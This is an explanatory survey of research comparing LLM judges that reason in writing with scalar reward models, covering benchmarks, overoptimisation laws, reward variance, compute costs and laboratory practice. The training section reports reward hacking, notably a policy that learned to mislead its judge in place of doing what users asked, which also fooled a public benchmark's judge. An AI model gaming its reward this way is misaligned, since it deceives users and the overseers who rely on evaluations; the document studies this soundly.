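A judge can use extra text to consider more criteria or to examine one question more thoroughly. *Beyond Length Scaling* compares these uses, which it calls breadth and depth, in judges built from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

To create breadth examples, the researchers sampled several critiques of the same pair of answers. They split each critique into units, each with a criterion, an assessment and a verdict, then merged the units and removed duplicates. For depth examples, a model first solved the task itself and then assessed the answers against its solution, usually on no more than three criteria. The researchers trained a mixed judge on breadth examples for questions of preference and depth examples for questions with right answers. They first trained all the judges to imitate 9,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 21,000 pairs,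 rewarding only the verdict.

These are average accuracies over the relevant parts of five benchmarks:

| Judge | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
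| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Breadth can mislead a judge, as in one published example that asked which chemical reaction is most likely. One answer correctly gave zinc with a silver salt, while the other went through every option and reached the wrong conclusion. The breadth judge preferred the second answer for being comprehensive, but the depth judge worked out the reaction and chose the first. In another example, the question was in Japanese. The depth judge focused on the historical content and preferred a detailed answer in English, while the breadth judge included language among its criteria and chose the answer in Japanese.

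After imitation, the breadth judge did better on preferences and the depth judge on correctness. Reinforcement learning then let the depth judge catch up on preferences, but the breadth judge was still 6.2 points behind on correctness. If a judge can use only one style, solving the task first therefore looks safer. The breadth judge also wrote the most, at 824 tokens per judgement compared with 702 for the depth judge, so writing too little does not explain its poor results on correctness.

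The mixed judge mostly learned on its own when to use each style. After imitation, it used the intended style 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 95%, although the reward did not depend on style. RM-R1 used an explicit instruction to make a similar distinction between chat and reasoning tasks.

Stronger judges seem to gain less from longer reasoning. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate computers. A higher thinking setting added a few points for the weakest judge and almost nothing for the best. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved only slightly with each increase in reasoning effort.

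### When there is no right answer

A short story has no correct answer that a judge could work out and compare against, so written reasoning loses one of its main benefits. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LitBench* with stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the better one, and it had to be posted later so that it hadn't simply had more time to collect votes. They trained judges on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 newer ones.

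The best Bradley-Terry model agreed with the votes 78% of the time, and a generative judge that answered with a single letter did about as well. When the generative judge wrote its reasoning first, agreement fell to 72%. Fein and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces noise when a judge assesses narrative quality.

The reasoning judge's training is a more likely cause of that drop than disagreement among readers, because all the judges were scored against the same labels. It was trained to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70.2% of the time, so it may have learned GPT-4.1's preferences along with its style. It had no reinforcement learning and gave only one judgement per pair. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a generative judge that writes its own criteria for each request, compared with about 78% for the best discriminative models. Its figure for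 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 73.1%, matches the one in *LitBench*, so both papers probably used the same test. If so, reasoning about stories doesn't have to lower agreement with readers' votes.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) seems to give much stronger evidence for reasoning. Its benchmark has 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, chosen so that grammar, facts and length don't give away the better one. The abstract reports 52.7% for scalar models and 81.8% for generative models that reason. But 81.8% is the score of a single model, the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, on the English pairs:

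| Generative judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 7B, from Qwen2.5 | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1, 14B, from a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1, 7B, from a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 56.8 | 50.3 |

All three write out their reasoning, so something else must explain the differences among them. The six scores average 64.6, and the best scalar model scored 62.6 in English. The scalar average is uncertain because two of the four scalar models are listed with identical English results in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Among 14 prompted language models, the ability to reason had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.08). OpenAI's o3 at high effort scored 48.1 in English, 20 points below Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first.

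### Poor judges and divided readers

Low agreement on questions of taste can mean that the judge is poor or that readers disagree. *Beyond Correctness* kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. Suppose two thirds of all readers prefer story A. A majority of three randomly chosen readers would favour A only 74% of the time, so even a judge that always picked the story most readers prefer would score 74% on such pairs.

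Disagreement among annotators can lower a judge's score towards 50%, but not well below it. On the 600 Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42.0%, about four standard errors below chance. It must have consistently favored qualities that the annotators disliked, an error that voting would reinforce. One judge scored 81.8% on the English pairs, so the labels for those pairs are consistent enough for the other judges to have done much better.

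In *STORYALIGN*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) found similar errors in judges of stories. Their benchmark has 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three others, so random guessing would score 25%. Three scalar reward models scored between 14.9% and 21.3%, and the best existing judge, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. They then trained Qwen3-8B as a reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories. It scored 75.0%, up from 53.5% when it was only prompted to judge. They didn't compare judging with and without written reasoning, but the result shows that much of the error came from the judges' training, not the labels.

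Some of the labels also reflect the preferences of language models, because four models ranked the stories first. People ranked the stories from scratch only if the models strongly disagreed, and otherwise checked the models' choice. These labels may favour judges that share those models' preferences. Existing judges did much worse when the preferred story was written by a human and the others by language models.

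Readers' preferences are also harder to match on new stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their Bradley-Terry model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. In an online study, people preferred the story the model ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. These percentages alone don't show how much of the mismatch comes from the model's errors and how much from readers disagreeing with each other.

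## Generative and scalar rewards in training language models

A judge's mistakes do more damage when it is used in training than when it picks one story out of 64. If the judge overrates a certain kind of answer, the language model being trained (the policy) learns to write more of that kind. The policy's answers also drift away from those the judge was trained on, so the judge has to extrapolate, as Pan and colleagues point out. A benchmark can't measure this because its answers don't change in response to the judge's scores.

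### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage from optimizing a policy too hard against a reward model. Human grading at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they replaced human graders with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, known as a gold judge. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained scalar reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then trained a policy against each one.

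The small models' scores kept rising during training. The gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell, an effect called overoptimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gold scores closely followed two formulas:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early benefit and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, and then falls. Larger reward models and more preference data raised gold scores. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimisation,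 which have no separate reward model.

How far can a policy safely go with a given amount of preference data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an approximate answer:

largest gain ∝ √min(K, log M)

Once the permitted KL divergence, K, exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more optimisation brings no real gain and may do harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it doubles the safe KL divergence but raises the largest gain by only 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and scalar models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

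The proof assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about which answers are good. A judge that can solve a mathematics problem itself has another source, so this limit need not apply to it.

### Accurate judges that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank answers perfectly and still train a policy poorly. If it scores a policy's eight answers between 0.500 and 0.501, the order may be right, but the differences are too small to change the policy much.

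Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the lower bound tenfold.

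They tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true standard. Some of their reward models learned from pairs of the policy's own answers, and others from answers by other models. They also built an artificial one that kept the true ranking but squeezed the scores together:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
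|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true standard itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model improved the policy more than training on the true standard. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one pass, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including the squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues don't suggest that accuracy is harmful. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always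 the best choice for best-of-N.

Low reward variance is a particular concern with generative judges that reason in writing, since they often give several answers equal or nearly equal scores. GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the standard deviation within each group, but this can exaggerate small differences. If seven answers score 9.0 and one scores 8.9, the lowest gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns, in a discussion of image generators, that such scaling can make a model overfit to trivial differences.

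### Training one model against different judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with modern judges. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train Qwen3 models as judges. Some learned to give a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO. The judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

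| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' grades from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as training continued |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell as training continued |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Fell as training continued |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Poor, with severe reward hacking |
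| 8B, imitated reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the best reasoning judge, yet the policies trained with it went wrong. Making the non-reasoning judges larger only delayed the decline.

The policies' answers weaken the case that these results make for longer reasoning. The best-scoring policy had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user asked, and it did so consistently in over 100 answers that the researchers inspected. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to rule this out didn't help. The same answers also fooled GPT-4.1 as the judge of a public benchmark, where a policy built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3. Training with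 the reasoning judges therefore still led to reward hacking, through a weakness that the gold judge shared.

Raychev and colleagues got the opposite ranking in creative writing. Their 32-billion-parameter gold judge answered without reasoning. Each policy repeatedly wrote two stories, a smaller judge picked one, and the policy trained on that preference. In seven of eight pairs of training runs matched by policy and judge size, the smaller judge that answered without reasoning produced the better policy at its peak. Its average lead over all eight pairs was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of direct comparisons.

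Training the judge for longer could also make the policy worse. A reasoning judge trained for 250 steps produced a better policy than the same judge trained for 300 steps, even though the judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3% between those points. Increasing the judge's size helped more reliably. In a statistical fit to these runs, doubling it added 136 Elo points for judges that answered immediately and 116 for those that reasoned first.

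In both studies, the judges that worked most like the gold judge did better than the others. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned, and their successful judges had copied its reasoning. Reasoning judges that hadn't copied it did no better than judges without reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answered without reasoning first, and so did their better teachers. They suggest that shared preferences might explain this but did not test it. A different, much larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from their policies and preferred the story from the policy trained without judge reasoning in 42 pairs, close to an even split. So neither study shows which kind of judge people would prefer as a teacher.

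*RRC* includes a scalar model and uses some tests that don't depend on a judge's opinion. Its scalar and generative judges learned from the same 40,500 preference labels, although only the generative ones also saw the annotators' written reasons. All of them then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench test open-ended chat, and MATH-500 has known answers:

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
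|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| 8B scalar | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| 8B generative, no reasoning | 35.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| 8B generative, reasoning | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| 8B generative, reasoning, counting wins | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| 8B generative, reasoning, counting wins, 8 votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |
| 3B generative, reasoning, counting wins, 8 votes | 37.5 | 58.2 | 48.4 |

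The first three judges in the table used a score or a probability as the reward, and they performed about equally well. The large improvement came from having the judge compare each new answer with a fixed set of reference answers and using the number of wins as the reward. This gives a finer scale than a probability that is nearly always close to 0 or 1. It also takes several judgements per answer, so part of the gain comes from extra test-time compute. The main comparison did not include win counts based on the scalar model's scores, so the method's advantage may not be specific to generative judges.

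The last row is a rare test in actual training of claim (b), that extra computation can make a judge as good as a larger one. Eight votes from the 3-billion-parameter judge gave about the same results as one from the 8-billion-parameter judge, with the policies averaging 42.1 and 42.3 over the study's five tests. But the eight small judgements take about three times as much computation as the single large one, so claim (c) fails here.

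Smaller comparisons give mixed results. For an online shop's search system, *SHE* (2025) reports an accuracy measure of 77.04 without a reward model, 77.31 with a scalar one and 77.66 with a generative one. *R-Align* (2026) trained policies against two generative judges with similar benchmark scores, but one of the policies collapsed. Scalar models have weaknesses too. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on pairs in which one answer was designed to exploit a reward model, and they scored the sound answer higher only 68% to 84% of the time. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

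*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues instead that training is robust to erroneous rewards. Both views can be right, depending on the kind of error. Random mistakes partly cancel over thousands of answers, but the policy can learn to exploit a consistent mistake.

### The cost of judging a whole run

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a fairly short training run, with batches of 512, eight answers per prompt and 90 steps. If each batch contains 512 prompts, the judge has to score

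512 × 8 × 90 = 368,640 answers

Suppose the judge has 8 billion parameters, each prompt and answer together take 1,000 tokens, and each written judgement takes another 1,000, about as many as Liu and colleagues' best judge wrote. If the judge reads each answer only once for all its votes, the totals are:

| Judging method | Tokens read and written | Relative to scalar |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 0.37 billion | 1 |
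| One written judgement per answer | 0.74 billion | 2 |
| 8 votes per answer | 3.3 billion | 9 |
| 32 votes per answer | 12.2 billion | 33 |
| One written comparison of every pair of answers to a prompt | 3.9 billion | 10.5 |

A scalar model with 32 billion parameters would take four times as much computation as the 8-billion one, but less than half as much as eight votes from the smaller generative judge. Training it on 40,000 preference pairs would add the equivalent of about one billion tokens in the table. Even if the developer used it for only one run, training and using it would take less computation than the eight votes. For large-scale training, extra votes are a poor substitute for a larger judge unless they improve the reward much more than they usually improve benchmark scores.

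The table also understates the difference in time, because a model processes many input tokens at once but generates output tokens one at a time. *RLBFF* (2025) counts a scalar reward as equivalent to generating one token. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight A100 processors each to train a policy and another four to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. Collecting eight votes per answer at the same speed might have required up to 32 machines for the judge. Switching from separate scores to pairwise comparisons made training take about six times as long on the same hardware.

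### Turning expensive judgements into training data

Developers can use distillation to avoid running a compute-intensive judge at every training step. They collect answers in advance, have the judge compare them once, and use the comparisons to train a reward model that takes less compute to run.

The votes can also show how strong a preference is. If 24 of 32 judgements favour answer A, the cheap model can learn from the share q = 0.75 instead of a plain win:

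loss = −q log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

This loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.75, so the model learns a score difference of 1.1. Casting 32 votes on each of 40,000 pairs takes 1.28 million judgements, and the scalar model trained on them can be reused in any number of runs. Casting 32 votes on every answer in the run above would take 11.8 million judgements, and the next run would need another 11.8 million.

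*RM-Distiller* (2026) describes distillation from generative models as the prevailing practice. It reports better results when the scalar model also learns the strength of each preference and keeps some of its ability to generate text. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system whose judge evaluates text in several steps. Its developers copied the judge, replaced the copy's language-modelling head with a scalar head and trained it to reproduce the judge's rankings. *Z-Reward* (2026) uses a similar method for images. A reasoning judge produces a probability for each possible score, and a smaller model learns to predict these probabilities directly.

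A judge doesn't have to be scalar to use little compute. For training with detailed rubrics, *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) distils a 32-billion-parameter judge into an 8-billion-parameter one that checks all the criteria in a single pass.

Here test-time compute produces training data rather than replacing training, and the lighter model can learn only what those data contain. Liu and colleagues' judges without reasoning learned from a strong reasoning model's scores and agreed with it closely on familiar answers, but policies trained with these judges still found ways to exploit them. One remedy is to have the compute-heavy judge label new answers from the policy as training goes on. Razin and colleagues' results support this, since reward models trained on the policy's own answers ranked such answers more accurately and gave them more widely separated scores. But every new round of labels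 takes more compute and passes on any mistakes that the compute-heavy judge makes consistently.

### What laboratories use

NVIDIA uses generative rewards for human preferences. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it used GRPO to train a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters as a judge. The judge discusses two answers, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. NVIDIA says it chose a generative model over a Bradley-Terry model because generative ones generalise better and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar method and compares every pair of answers to each prompt. It also adjusts the rewards for length, to encourage shorter answers of the same quality.

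DeepSeek combines several kinds of reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model and rubric-based training data for tasks that are hard to verify. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trains separate experts for subjects such as mathematics and programming, then merges more than ten of them into one model. The merging stage needs no reward model because the new model learns to match the experts' token probabilities on text it generates itself.

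*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new post-training algorithms. It attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to larger, more varied and more verifiable sets of synthetic tasks and training environments. This is evidence for improving the training data rather than the algorithm, though the report doesn't compare either with using more compute to judge outputs.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online marketplace Shopee, uses a much smaller generative judge, built on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The judge compares each answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if the new answer is at least as good and 0 if it is worse. Shopee freezes the judge before the main training, so it can't adapt if training leads the policy to exploit a weakness in it.

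The survey also lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the models whose developers use rubric-like criteria. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing include creativity and consistency over long conversations. But the survey notes that laboratories often document these practices only partly, so their reports don't reliably show how many still use scalar reward models.
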